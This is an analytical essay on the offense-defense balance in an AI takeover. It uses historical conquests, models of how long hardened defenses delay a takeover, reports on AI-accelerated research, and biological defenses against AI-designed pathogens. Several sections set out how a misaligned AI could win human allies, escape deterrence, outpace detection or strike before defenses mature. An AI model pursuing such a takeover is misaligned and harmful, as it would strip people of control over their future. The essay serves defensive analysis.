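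In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis split the offense-defense balance into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. The second is whether it is better to strike first or to absorb the other side's blow. Later scholars have mostly focused on the first question. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a country has spent $1 billion on its army and an invader would need a $3 billion army to conquer it, the balance is 3:1.

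Glaser and Kaufmann think critics have exaggerated how hard the offense-defense balance is to measure. But governments have badly misjudged it even for weapons they already owned. Jervis describes how Bismarck's quick victories led European leaders before 1914 to expect that attackers would win the next war easily. Trenches and machine guns then held both sides in place for years.

### A different balance for each pair of opponents

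How much an attacker must spend relative to the defender depends on the attacker's goal. The Course Correct, a blog, gives the example of a mountainous country with a small population. An invader might have to spend three times as much as the defender to seize half the country, but only as much as the defender to seize all of it, because the defenders are too few to guard the whole territory. Similarly, the ratio for an AI trying to rob a bank differs from the ratio for one trying to disable every army.

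The ratio also depends on skill. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton 2017) estimates that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably cost the United States and Israel more than it cost Iran, and that it set Iran's nuclear program back by less than three months. The main expense was intelligence, because much of the necessary knowledge was in engineers' heads rather than on computers. Slayton concludes that the balance is meaningful only for a specific operation between specific opponents. In a later exchange published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, she attributes the balance to each side's skill at managing complex technology and the complexity of its goals.

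Nobody can therefore determine the offense-defense balance for a superintelligence from past attacks, because any figure from them depends partly on the attackers' skill. An AI that could work out the centrifuge settings for itself might have spent far less than the spies did.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that an overall verdict probably wouldn't be very useful, because defenders should try to shift the balance their way whichever side it favors now. That is a good reason to buy cheap defenses, but it doesn't show that people can shift the balance far enough to matter, and they might shift it the wrong way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI developed for defense may speed up offense too, and treats the problem of steering the balance as unsolved.

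### What happens when both sides spend more

The balance can change even if nobody invents anything. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, study what happens when attacker and defender both increase their spending. One of their models is a race to find flaws in software. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so a flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. The software has N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left. If the attacker spends A and the defender spends D, the expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows is

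S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share that the defender has missed. With 100 flaws, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws for an attacker with equal effort | Usable flaws for an attacker with ten times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
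| 99 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

If both sides spend equally, raising both budgets helps the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and helps the defender after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe get the same pattern in a model of invasions. Small armies leave gaps where an attacker can concentrate its forces, while a large enough defending army can cover the whole front.

Being much stronger also helps the attacker less as the defender repairs more flaws, because no amount of effort lets an attacker use a repaired flaw. When the defender has found and repaired 10 flaws, an attacker that puts in ten times the defender's effort has ten times as many usable flaws as an attacker that only matches it. When the defender has repaired 90, the stronger attacker has only one more usable flaw than the equal one.

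However, the AI may need only one flaw, and one is still left after 99 repairs. If only a superintelligence could recognize 20 of the 100 flaws, human defenders could never get the number below 20. The model also sets the number of flaws in advance, but if programmers keep adding new code, defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them. On the other hand, Garfinkel and Dafoe show that defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which might happen if they use similar tools.

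The defender in this model is everyone with an interest in repairing the software, but in practice some of them lag behind. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that companies benefit when suppliers such as Apple or Google improve their security, but often run enough software of their own to need further investment in security.

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together produce the shift from offense to defense. A fully defended point must hold. Defenders must be able to defend every point fully if they spend enough. If they spend less, the attacker must be able to exploit some gap. An attack that fails at every point must fail overall.

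They think missile defense probably doesn't meet the second condition. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting. Then 4 percent of the missiles get through on average, or 0.4 missiles if the attacker fires 10 and 40 if it fires 1,000. The attacker gains whenever both sides scale up. The ship could prevent this only by firing so many interceptors that they would get in one another's way.

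Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens and phishing for future work, so their paper doesn't settle whether defenses against them behave more like software repair or missile defense. Their general model also has a single round, so it cannot represent an attacker that becomes more capable while the defender is still making repairs.

### Does the balance ever change much?

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technological progress, argues that past technological revolutions barely changed the balance between offense and defense, so anyone who expects AI to overturn it has to show why. One of his main pieces of evidence is a chart of war deaths per capita from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies enormously from year to year but has almost no long-run trend, even though weapons advanced from swords to tanks and aircraft. He adds that computing power has become about ten million times cheaper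 since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks haven't overwhelmed the internet, and that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold with no noticeable change in biological attacks.

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replies that death rates don't measure the offense-defense balance. Strong defenses can make a war longer and deadlier, as they did in the First World War. He suggests using territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States control about 30 percent of the world's land, and he is confident that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled far less than 1 percent. O'Keefe also argued that the worst wars have become deadlier, but he moved away from this claim after a reader objected that a few very large wars can't establish a trend.

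The evidence from computing has a related weakness. Losses can stay small even when the offense-defense balance changes a great deal, because people keep their valuables where they can defend them. For example, people entrusted their savings to the internet only once encryption was good enough to protect the money.

O'Keefe also objects that even if Tabarrok were right about the long run, an attacker needs an advantage only for long enough to win. If its victims lose power permanently, a later return to the normal balance doesn't help them.

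### How an AI differs from a human attacker

Tabarrok suggests that the offense-defense balance is stable because every attacker is also a defender. Invaders have to hold the land they take, and hackers have to protect their own computers. A technology that makes attack easier therefore also threatens the people who use it. This reasoning may not apply to a superintelligence.

Unlike people, an AI may not need a habitable Earth. O'Keefe imagines one that makes the atmosphere unbreathable. People would have to live in sealed shelters, while the AI would lose little if machines maintained its hardware. But an AI that still depended on people to run power stations would have to replace them before attacking, and defenders might notice that.

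Threats of retaliation may also deter an AI less than they deter a state. States deter one another by threatening cities and armies that can't be hidden. An AI could store copies of itself in many places, and it has no population to protect. Deterrence by denial could still work, since it doesn't rely on punishment.

The third difference is speed. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that the chance of a breach is very sensitive to how quickly defenders detect an intruder compared with how quickly it gets past each defense. Suppose an attacker has to get past five defenses in a row, and at each one, the time it needs to get through and the time defenders need to catch it both follow exponential distributions. If defenders are r times as fast on average, the attacker gets past each defense with probability 1/(1 + r). When defenders are twice as fast, it gets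 past all five about 0.4 percent of the time. If the attacker then becomes a hundred times faster and the defenders don't speed up, it succeeds about 91 percent of the time.

Defenders can slow an intruder down, for instance by requiring human approval for risky actions or by limiting transfers. The same paper notes that attackers often choose to move slowly to avoid setting off alarms. These measures work inside systems the defenders run, so they don't slow an AI that is designing its next weapon elsewhere.

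### Tenochtitlan and Cajamarca

Spain's conquests in the Americas show how far a small force could get with better weapons. In April 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, was an island city of more than 200,000 people. The Aztecs had no steel, horses or gunpowder, but Spanish guns were slow to reload, and Cortés's men fought mostly with swords. Cortés entered the city peacefully and took the emperor hostage. In mid-1520 the inhabitants drove the Spaniards out and inflicted heavy losses on them. Cortés returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards, at least 80,000 indigenous allies and 13 boats, and the city fell that August.

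The Aztecs had two years to adapt, and they learned to fix captured swords to long poles and drive stakes into the lake bed to trap the Spanish boats. But smallpox had killed many of them, including a new emperor, and the besiegers cut off their food and fresh water. Around 99 percent of the attacking army came from Tlaxcala and other cities that opposed the Aztecs. Cortés's weapons helped him win those allies, but 1,000 Spaniards could not have besieged the city alone.

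At Cajamarca in November 1532, the Inca defenders had almost no time to learn. Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers, while the Inca emperor Atahualpa had an army of tens of thousands nearby. An epidemic and a civil war had already weakened the empire. Atahualpa came to a meeting in the town square with several thousand mostly unarmed attendants. The Spaniards attacked from hiding, killed many of them and captured him. Surprise decided the outcome, and holding Atahualpa hostage then protected the Spaniards from the army outside. A few years later Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital, Cuzco.

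In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) compares the conquests of Cortés and Pizarro with those of Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the same period. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes take over large regions with only a moderate lead in technology and cunning. He guesses that much of the cunning was experience, because the Europeans had already conquered other peoples and the defenders had never faced such invaders. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes conquest as persuading people to obey, with each victory bringing allies for the next. An AI might therefore take over without vastly superior weapons.

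Kokotajlo says he isn't a historian. Readers, including Matthew Barnett, argued that disease had been decisive. In response, he limited his claim to times of chaos, but he dropped that limit after reading three histories. Afonso's victories support him on disease, since plague played no part in them.

Another correction comes from the historian Matthew Restall, whose *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* stresses that indigenous peoples were rivals who looked for allies against one another. The Tlaxcalans used Cortés against the Aztecs just as he used them, and Spain later rewarded them with privileges. Kokotajlo also underestimates how often such ventures failed. Afonso could not take Aden in 1513, and Spain did not conquer the last independent Maya kingdom until 1697. In southern Chile, the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, in 1553. Their leader, Lautaro, had learned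 how the Spaniards fought while working as Valdivia's groom. The Mapuche adopted horses and kept much of their territory independent for about three centuries.

If a moderate lead is sometimes enough for a takeover, people have reason to worry about AIs well below superintelligence. But the Mapuche also faced a moderate lead, and they survived because they learned in time. Kokotajlo's argument therefore suggests that the takeover threshold may be low today, but it doesn't rule out raising that threshold through preparation.

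### Defenders who had time to prepare

In 1494 Charles VIII of France invaded Italy with mobile cannons that could break tall medieval walls within hours or days. Italian states knew how cannons worked and had some of their own, so the technological gap was smaller than in Mexico. When French guns breached a wall at Pisa in 1500, the defenders had already raised an earth rampart behind it, and the assault failed. Over the following three decades, engineers developed low, thick walls backed with earth, with angled bastions that projected outward so defenders could fire along every stretch of wall. Sieges of well-fortified towns again took months.

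The new walls worked because their earth absorbed cannonballs that would have shattered stone, but they were very expensive. Siena spent so much on fortifications in the 1550s that it had little money left for troops, and it surrendered in 1555 with many of the fortifications unfinished.

Māori fighters in New Zealand solved a similar problem with far fewer resources. On 29 April 1864, about 1,700 British troops attacked about 230 defenders at Gate Pā, near Tauranga. British artillery bombarded the fort for most of the day. The defenders waited in covered trenches and shelters, then shot the soldiers who stormed in, and the British lost more than 100 killed and wounded. Māori had fought one another with muskets for decades and had first faced British artillery in 1845, which gave them nearly twenty years to redesign their forts.

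The defenders slipped away on the night of their victory. Less than eight weeks later, the British caught them at Te Ranga and defeated them because they hadn't had time to finish a new set of trenches with the same design. More than 100 Māori died, and the colonial government later confiscated land in the area.

By the time Italy fought Ethiopia at Adwa on 1 March 1896, the gap in weapons was small. Emperor Menelik II had been in a treaty dispute with Italy for about six years and had bought many modern rifles, some of them from Italy. He brought perhaps 100,000 soldiers against fewer than 20,000 under Italian command. The Italian columns lost contact with one another in the mountains, and the Ethiopians defeated them separately. Ethiopia won because of its numbers, its rifles and Italian mistakes, and Italy recognized its independence later that year. Italy invaded again in 1935, this time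 with many aircraft and poison gas, and took the capital within eight months.

### What carries over to an AI

None of these attackers became more intelligent during their wars. Cortés's army grew between 1519 and 1521 by adding allies, reinforcements and boats. Italy took 39 years to return to Ethiopia with much better weapons. In a fast takeoff, an AI might make a comparable advance while people were still repairing the damage from its first attack.

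The comparison is therefore weakest where it relies on defenders learning. Bastions took about thirty years to develop and the Māori forts nearly twenty, whereas the takeoff in AI 2027 lasts nine months. People would need to have most of their defenses in place before it began. One encouraging precedent is that the earth rampart worked against cannons its builders had never seen. But those were still cannons, and a superintelligence might find a way to avoid the defenses altogether.

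The importance of allies applies better to AI, because it doesn't depend on how fast the attacker learns. Until it has enough robots, an AI needs people to work for it, and it could find them by taking sides in existing conflicts. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the advisers end up ruling both. Air filters and secure software would do little to prevent that. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to accept Cortés's help against a dangerous neighbor, and a government with enemies might have equally good reasons to accept an AI's protection.

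## How much time does a higher takeover threshold buy?

Defenses built before a takeoff might hold an AI off for a while. How long depends on how much more capable the AI must become to get past them, and on how quickly it improves.

### A threshold set by the AI and the world together

The takeover threshold depends on the world's defenses as well as on the AI, so testing the AI alone can't reveal it. It can fall without any new AI, for instance if an army puts its drones under the control of an existing one. Carlsmith adds that crossing it is a matter of degree. Humanity is more exposed if AIs have more ways to take over, or if fewer AIs have to cooperate to do it.

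Treating capability as a single number is a simplification, because an AI can improve at one skill much faster than at another. Suppose an AI could take over with a score of 10 in hacking or 20 in persuasion. Both scores start at 5 and double every four months, so it succeeds by hacking after four months. If better software raises the hacking requirement eightfold, to 80, the AI instead succeeds by persuasion after eight months. The better software delays takeover by four months, rather than the twelve it would if hacking were the only route.

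### Three kinds of growth

Suppose capability doubles every T, and hardening multiplies the capability needed for a takeover by f. The AI then has to double a further log₂(f) times, so

delay = T × log₂(f).

If f is 8, the AI needs three more doublings. That takes twelve months if T is four months, but only six weeks if T is two weeks. Each doubling of the threshold adds the same amount of time, so defenders who want twice the delay must raise f from 8 to 64. Halving the speed of AI progress would also double the delay.

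Growth might instead be hyperbolic, with the rate of improvement rising with the square of capability C:

dC/dt = kC².

An AI that is twice as capable then improves four times as fast, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The solution is C = 1/(k(t* − t)), which becomes infinite at a finite time t*. Call R the time left before t* when the AI reaches the old threshold. When it reaches a threshold f times as high, R/f is left, so

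delay = R × (1 − 1/f).

The delay can never exceed R, however large f is. Capability can't become infinite, but the formula is a reasonable approximation if growth follows this curve until well past the higher threshold.

| Increase in the threshold (f) | Delay if capability doubles every four months | Delay if it doubles every two weeks | Delay if growth is hyperbolic with four months left |
|---|---|---|---|
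| 2 | 4 months | 2 weeks | 2 months |
| 8 | 12 months | 6 weeks | 3.5 months |
| 64 | 24 months | 12 weeks | 3.9 months |

Capability might also level off, for example because developers run out of data or chips for experiments. If capability stops at five times the old threshold, raising the threshold fourfold only delays takeover, while raising it eightfold prevents takeover for as long as the limit on capability lasts.

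Hardening gains more time when an AI's capability is approaching a ceiling. Suppose an AI starts from zero and covers half the remaining distance to its ceiling every four months. It reaches half the ceiling after four months and seven-eighths after twelve, so raising the takeover threshold from one-half to seven-eighths of the ceiling gains eight months. If capability instead doubled every four months, the same 1.75-fold increase in the threshold would gain just over three months.

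### What decides the curve

People who agree on how good the defenses are can still disagree about hardening because they expect AI capability to grow differently. Someone who expects it to double every two weeks might accept that defenses could make takeover eight times as hard and still see little use in them. Someone who expects it to level off might hope that modest defenses will be enough. Buterin writes in *My response to AI 2027* that his arguments become more compelling the longer superhuman AI takes to arrive.

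In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model how better AI speeds up AI research. They ask how much the pace of discovery rises when algorithms become 1 percent more efficient, with the number of human researchers and the amount of compute held fixed. If the pace rises by less than 1 percent, growth slows. If it rises by exactly 1 percent, growth is exponential. If it rises by more, growth keeps accelerating without any extra people or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. A rise of 2 percent gives the hyperbolic curve above.

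Capability can keep growing even as its percentage growth rate falls. If each 1% increase in capability raises the pace of discovery by only half a percent, capability grows with the square of time. An AI that took two years to climb from almost nothing to the old threshold would then need over three and a half more years to reach one eight times as high.

An acceleration can also be temporary. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power needed for that process to zero, the total would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues think such "growth spurts" are likely, because AI will probably help more with some parts of training than with others. If a spurt ended between the old threshold and the new one, hardening would prevent a takeover until something else raised capability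 again.

### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon devised by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, the horizon now grows about tenfold a year, doubling in a little under four months. METR's earlier estimate of the doubling time was seven months. The post predicts that slower growth will return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending on compute.

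These measurements are rough. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50 percent success rate. The upper estimate was more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

A short doubling time doesn't show that AI is driving its own progress, because companies also keep adding chips and researchers. Cunningham and colleagues therefore tried to estimate the feedback itself. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. In their model, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if

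(return to research) × (gain in research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1.

The index rises 6.5 points when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7. The calculation uses a return to research of about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Each additional index point must then raise research productivity by at least 15 percent.

To see how close AI companies are, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Anthropic models that are 16 points apart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers had said that AI made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely too high, but even if it is right, it comes to only 9 percent per point. They conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough but was probably getting stronger. Two of them write in a note for METR (2026)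 that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Some evidence also suggests diminishing returns. The Decoder describes an experiment in which METR asked six AI models to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Contributors had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated, very roughly, that the human work for another 1 percent speedup cost about $2,500. The AIs could spend up to $10,000, enough for about 4 percent at that price, but made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) examines the claim that AI only takes the low-hanging fruit by comparing an AI working on an algorithm to a robot helping to pick apples.

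### Has progress already doubled in speed?

Anthropic's warning line is a doubling of its overall pace of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026 it reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report, where it put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that it had already passed that level. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the line.

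METR published a broader study on the same day, 5 November, after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. Its best estimate is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Researchers still lead the work, and AI mostly assists them.

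Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR warns that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. It saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year, but has little confidence in that finding.

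In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes the line of Anthropic's test scores as suddenly becoming about twice as steep around October 2025. If this estimate is right, hardening now gives about half as much time as it did at the earlier pace, so a defense that would have held for twelve months would hold for about six. A single change of slope fits exponential growth with a shorter doubling time, while hyperbolic growth would keep making the line steeper. A year of scores may be too little to tell the two apart.

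In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) gives a reason to expect further acceleration. Progress comes from training compute as well as better algorithms, so she estimates that researchers would have to find better algorithms two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. They also need compute for experiments, which AI assistance doesn't supply. In a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally, their labor would have to become four to nine times as productive. Improvements also get harder to find, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She guesses that AI now makes researchers' labor about ten times as productive.

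If that help keeps compounding, Cotra's "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. Hardening could then delay a takeover by only a few months, unless progress slowed after AI passed today's threshold. But her tenfold figure is a rough inference from METR's estimate. Anthropic's staff reported a similar gain, about twelvefold, though METR considered their reports very weak evidence. The RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published a few weeks before METR's study, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

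### Why task length doesn't measure the ability to take over

Putting a measured doubling time straight into the delay formula may give the wrong delay, because a time horizon is based on how long a task takes a person, and a takeover depends on much else. An AI would also have to hide, recover when people interfered, and succeed at things it couldn't practice. So if defenses forced an AI to complete an eight-month project instead of a one-month one, f might not be 8, and the delay might not be a year.

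The estimate could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to accelerate first in areas where results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics. If so, defenses against hacking might buy less time than the average pace of progress suggests, while defenses against political manipulation might buy more. An AI that does badly on long tasks could still be dangerous if many copies of it shared the work.

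### What people do with the time

A delay can prevent a takeover only if people use it. Suppose governments need six months to agree to shut down a dangerous AI. A six-week delay would end before they agreed, while a twelve-month delay would leave them six months to carry out the shutdown. If they never start talking, either delay lets people live a little longer but doesn't prevent the takeover. The AI might also attempt a takeover before its chances are best if it expects the defenses to improve.

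Carlsmith thinks the most valuable time is the "sweet spot," when AIs are helpful enough but can't yet take over. Suppose AIs become helpful enough at a capability of 1 and able to take over at 2, and capability doubles every four months. The sweet spot then lasts four months. If hardening raises the takeover threshold eightfold, to 16, the sweet spot lasts sixteen months.

Carlsmith worries that AI companies might still pass through this range too quickly, or that the range might not exist, because AIs capable enough to help might already be capable enough to take over. He therefore thinks this range would be an especially good time to slow development, since people could use the AIs they already had to study alignment or build further defenses. If companies used those AIs mainly to build stronger ones, capability would double faster and the sixteen months would shrink.

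## Could biological defenses hold against a superintelligent designer of pathogens?

Biological attacks are a severe test of societal hardening because an AI can't catch a disease. A state that releases a contagious weapon risks infecting its own people, which is a strong reason not to use one, whereas an AI would lose only the humans it still needed. A pathogen also copies itself, so a small release can infect people far from where it started. AI 2027 ends with a biological attack, and Buterin's reply to the scenario begins with that attack.

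Some people who worry about misaligned AI see little point in biological defenses. Wiblin (2026), in *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, sums up their view as "We're just toast, no matter what." He thinks they could be right if a takeoff lasts only weeks. His guest Richard Moulange, a biosecurity researcher, replies that even a superintelligence would need a laboratory, equipment, DNA and people to do the work, and that defenders can make each of these harder to get.

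### The four pillars

Andrew Snyder-Beattie leads biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, a funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, he set out a plan with four "pillars". The first is protective equipment, mainly masks. The second is "biohardening", or making buildings that keep pathogens out or kill them in the air. The third is detecting a new pathogen before it infects much of the population. The fourth is medical countermeasures such as vaccines and antibiotics. The first three allow time to develop the fourth, since a new vaccine takes months at best.

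Snyder-Beattie thinks the first three will keep working as technology advances, because they rely on constraints every pathogen faces. A pathogen has to enter a body to do harm and spread widely to cause a catastrophe, and that spread gives people a chance to find it. A filter catches a particle when the particle hits one of its fibers, and whether that happens depends on the particle's size and motion.

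Medicines usually depend on knowing the pathogen. Defenders could list likely threats and prepare a drug for each, but Snyder-Beattie expects this to fail against a determined attacker, who can choose a pathogen that isn't on the list. *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* reports that the US federal program for countermeasures has still put most of its budget into products that each target a single pathogen, and is poorly set up to invest in filters, germ-killing lamps and better respirators.

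### What masks can do, and what they cost

The mask Snyder-Beattie recommends is an elastomeric respirator, a reusable silicone mask with replaceable filters. It lets through about 1 percent of particles. If it also filters the air its wearer breathes out, an infected person releases 1 percent of the usual amount and another wearer inhales 1 percent of that:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

Exposure falls 10,000-fold. Snyder-Beattie believes this would stop even measles, because there is a limit to how much aerosol a person can breathe out.

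The calculation assumes that the masks fit and stay on. Suppose two people work in the same room for eight hours and both take their masks off for the same five minutes to eat. Being unprotected for that 1 percent or so of the time cuts their protection over the whole day from 10,000-fold to about 100-fold. If they eat at different times, it stays above 3,000-fold. People also need somewhere to eat and sleep unmasked, so masks are not enough without the second pillar. Beards break the seal too. At the time of the interview, Snyder-Beattie had not yet worn the mask for a full working week.

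The plan's goal is to give 30 million American workers a respirator within 24 hours of an emergency for less than $500 million, which allows about $17 per mask. Snyder-Beattie is reasonably confident that manufacturers could get the price down to $10, but in 2025 such a mask cost about $50. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) also used a price of about $50 when it recommended that the US government start by buying 200,000 masks for about $10 million. At that price, 30 million masks would cost $1.5 billion, three times the plan's figure but still far less than the roughly $10 billion a year that Snyder-Beattie says the United States spends on missile defense.

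RAND's *Personal Protective Equipment Prioritization and Demand* (2026) estimates that between 5.3 million and 85.7 million American workers would need protection in a respiratory pandemic, depending on which industries have to keep running and how many people can work from home. Protecting all 85.7 million at $50 each would cost about $4.3 billion.

Disposable masks run out much faster. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* counts about 50 million essential workers. The 2022 federal stockpile of about 540 million disposable N95 masks would have given each of them one a day for less than eleven days. The American Medical Manufacturers Association's *New York Hands Out Chinese Masks During Wildfire Smoke Emergency* (2026) claims that its members could make up to 1.5 billion N95s a year in an emergency.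 Even if this trade group is right, that is at most thirty masks per worker per year.

### What has happened since October 2025

Much of the recent activity has been research and preparation. In July 2026, GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter for groups working on catastrophic biological risks, listed several Coefficient Giving grants for research on protecting indoor spaces. The nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity had opened its first call for proposals on detecting pathogens nobody has described. Intercept, a new $500 million fund that aims to end respiratory infections, was looking for someone to lead its scientific work.

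There is less sign of large purchases for civilians. In May 2026, BlueDot Impact's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* still described a national stockpile for critical workers as the goal of a future two-to-three-year campaign. The US Department of War ordered reusable half masks from Avon Protection in 2026, but for special forces. France has a larger civilian reserve, which its government said could protect the country for at least three months of an epidemic (Erkul Dayanc, *France says mask stock sufficient for 'at least 3 months'*, 2026). Its protection against a severe pathogen depends on how many of the masks are respirators, since surgical masks leak much more.

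### A silent infection

The pathogens in AI 2027 spread without symptoms until the AI triggers them. Doctors would miss them, because doctors usually discover a new disease when patients arrive with unexplained symptoms. HIV typically takes eight to ten years to cause severe symptoms, and it spread for decades before anyone identified it. If an airborne virus behaved the same way, most people could catch it before they had any reason to wear a mask.

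The Nucleic Acid Observatory, an American monitoring project, looks for such infections in sewage. Its staff sequence the genetic material in samples from more than 20 sites and search for anything unusual, instead of testing for particular diseases. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes an AI tool that ranks the suspicious sequences so experts can look at the most worrying ones first.

The plan's goal is to find a new pathogen by the time it has infected 0.1 percent of the population. If infections double every three days, the time until half the population has caught it is

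3 × log₂(50 / 0.1) ≈ 27 days.

In October 2025, Snyder-Beattie expected the observatory to reach only about 1 percent by the end of that year, which would leave 17 days. Laboratories and officials would need some of those days before anyone acted. Detecting the infection at a tenth of the prevalence gains ten days but costs roughly ten times as much, because the laboratory has to sequence ten times as much material.

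With monitoring in place, a slow infection is easier to handle than a fast one. If infections doubled every month, detection at 0.1 percent of the population would leave about nine months to respond.

Monitoring can still miss a dangerous pathogen. Technicians remove common bacteria from the samples to make rare viruses easier to find, and they might also remove a dangerous bacterium that resembles a harmless one. Snyder-Beattie also accepts that AI could help an attacker disguise a pathogen. He expects checking a sequence to be easier than designing one, so he thinks defenders with equally good tools would win. But they may not win if the designer is a superintelligence and the checker is a much weaker AI. Air filters that run all the time are a useful backup because they slow the spread of an infection that nobody has noticed.

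### Could better air and testing stop measles?

Buterin doesn't rely on masks. In *My response to AI 2027*, he guesses that cleaner air would cut transmission fourfold, that immediate testing and quarantine would cut it threefold, and that strengthening people's immune defenses would cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together that makes

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

He gives a range of 10- to 20-fold and says that this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

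Epidemiologists describe how contagious a disease is by its reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune. For measles they commonly put it at 12 to 18. An outbreak dies out if defenses push R below 1. If R stays above 1, a simple model in which everyone mixes evenly gives the share of people who eventually catch the disease, z, as the solution of

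z = 1 − e^(−Rz).

| Cut in transmission | Outcome if R starts at 12 | Outcome if R starts at 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 7-fold | R = 1.7, 68% infected | R = 2.5, 89% infected |
| 10-fold | R = 1.2, 31% infected | R = 1.8, 73% infected |
| 18-fold | R = 0.67, outbreak dies out | R = 1, borderline |
| 20-fold | R = 0.6, outbreak dies out | R = 0.9, outbreak dies out |

Buterin's claim about measles therefore holds at the top of his range but fails at the bottom. If building owners clean the air in only half the places where people infect one another, the fourfold improvement shrinks to 1.6-fold overall, and the total shrinks to about 7-fold (first row).

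The threefold gain from testing also requires a test that recognizes the new pathogen. Until laboratories have one, the other two measures together cut R sixfold. That would have been enough to stop the original strain of COVID-19, whose R was around 2 to 3, but it would leave measles with an R of 2 to 3.

In this model, defenses against pathogens behave more like Garfinkel and Dafoe's software repair than like missile defense. Cutting R from 5 to 2.5 spares about a tenth of the population, and halving it again to 1.25 spares another half. The last reductions help the most, so defenders who stop partway gain little.

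### Mirror bacteria

A harder case is a pathogen that doesn't need infected people to spread it. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. A mirror bacterium would have both reversed. Nobody has made one. Immune systems recognize molecules partly by shape, so they might fail to detect it. It could infect animals and perhaps plants as well as people, and persist in soil and dust. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance that a release would be catastrophic above 10 percent but not above 80 percent. Buterin concedes that his biological arguments don't cover mirror life.

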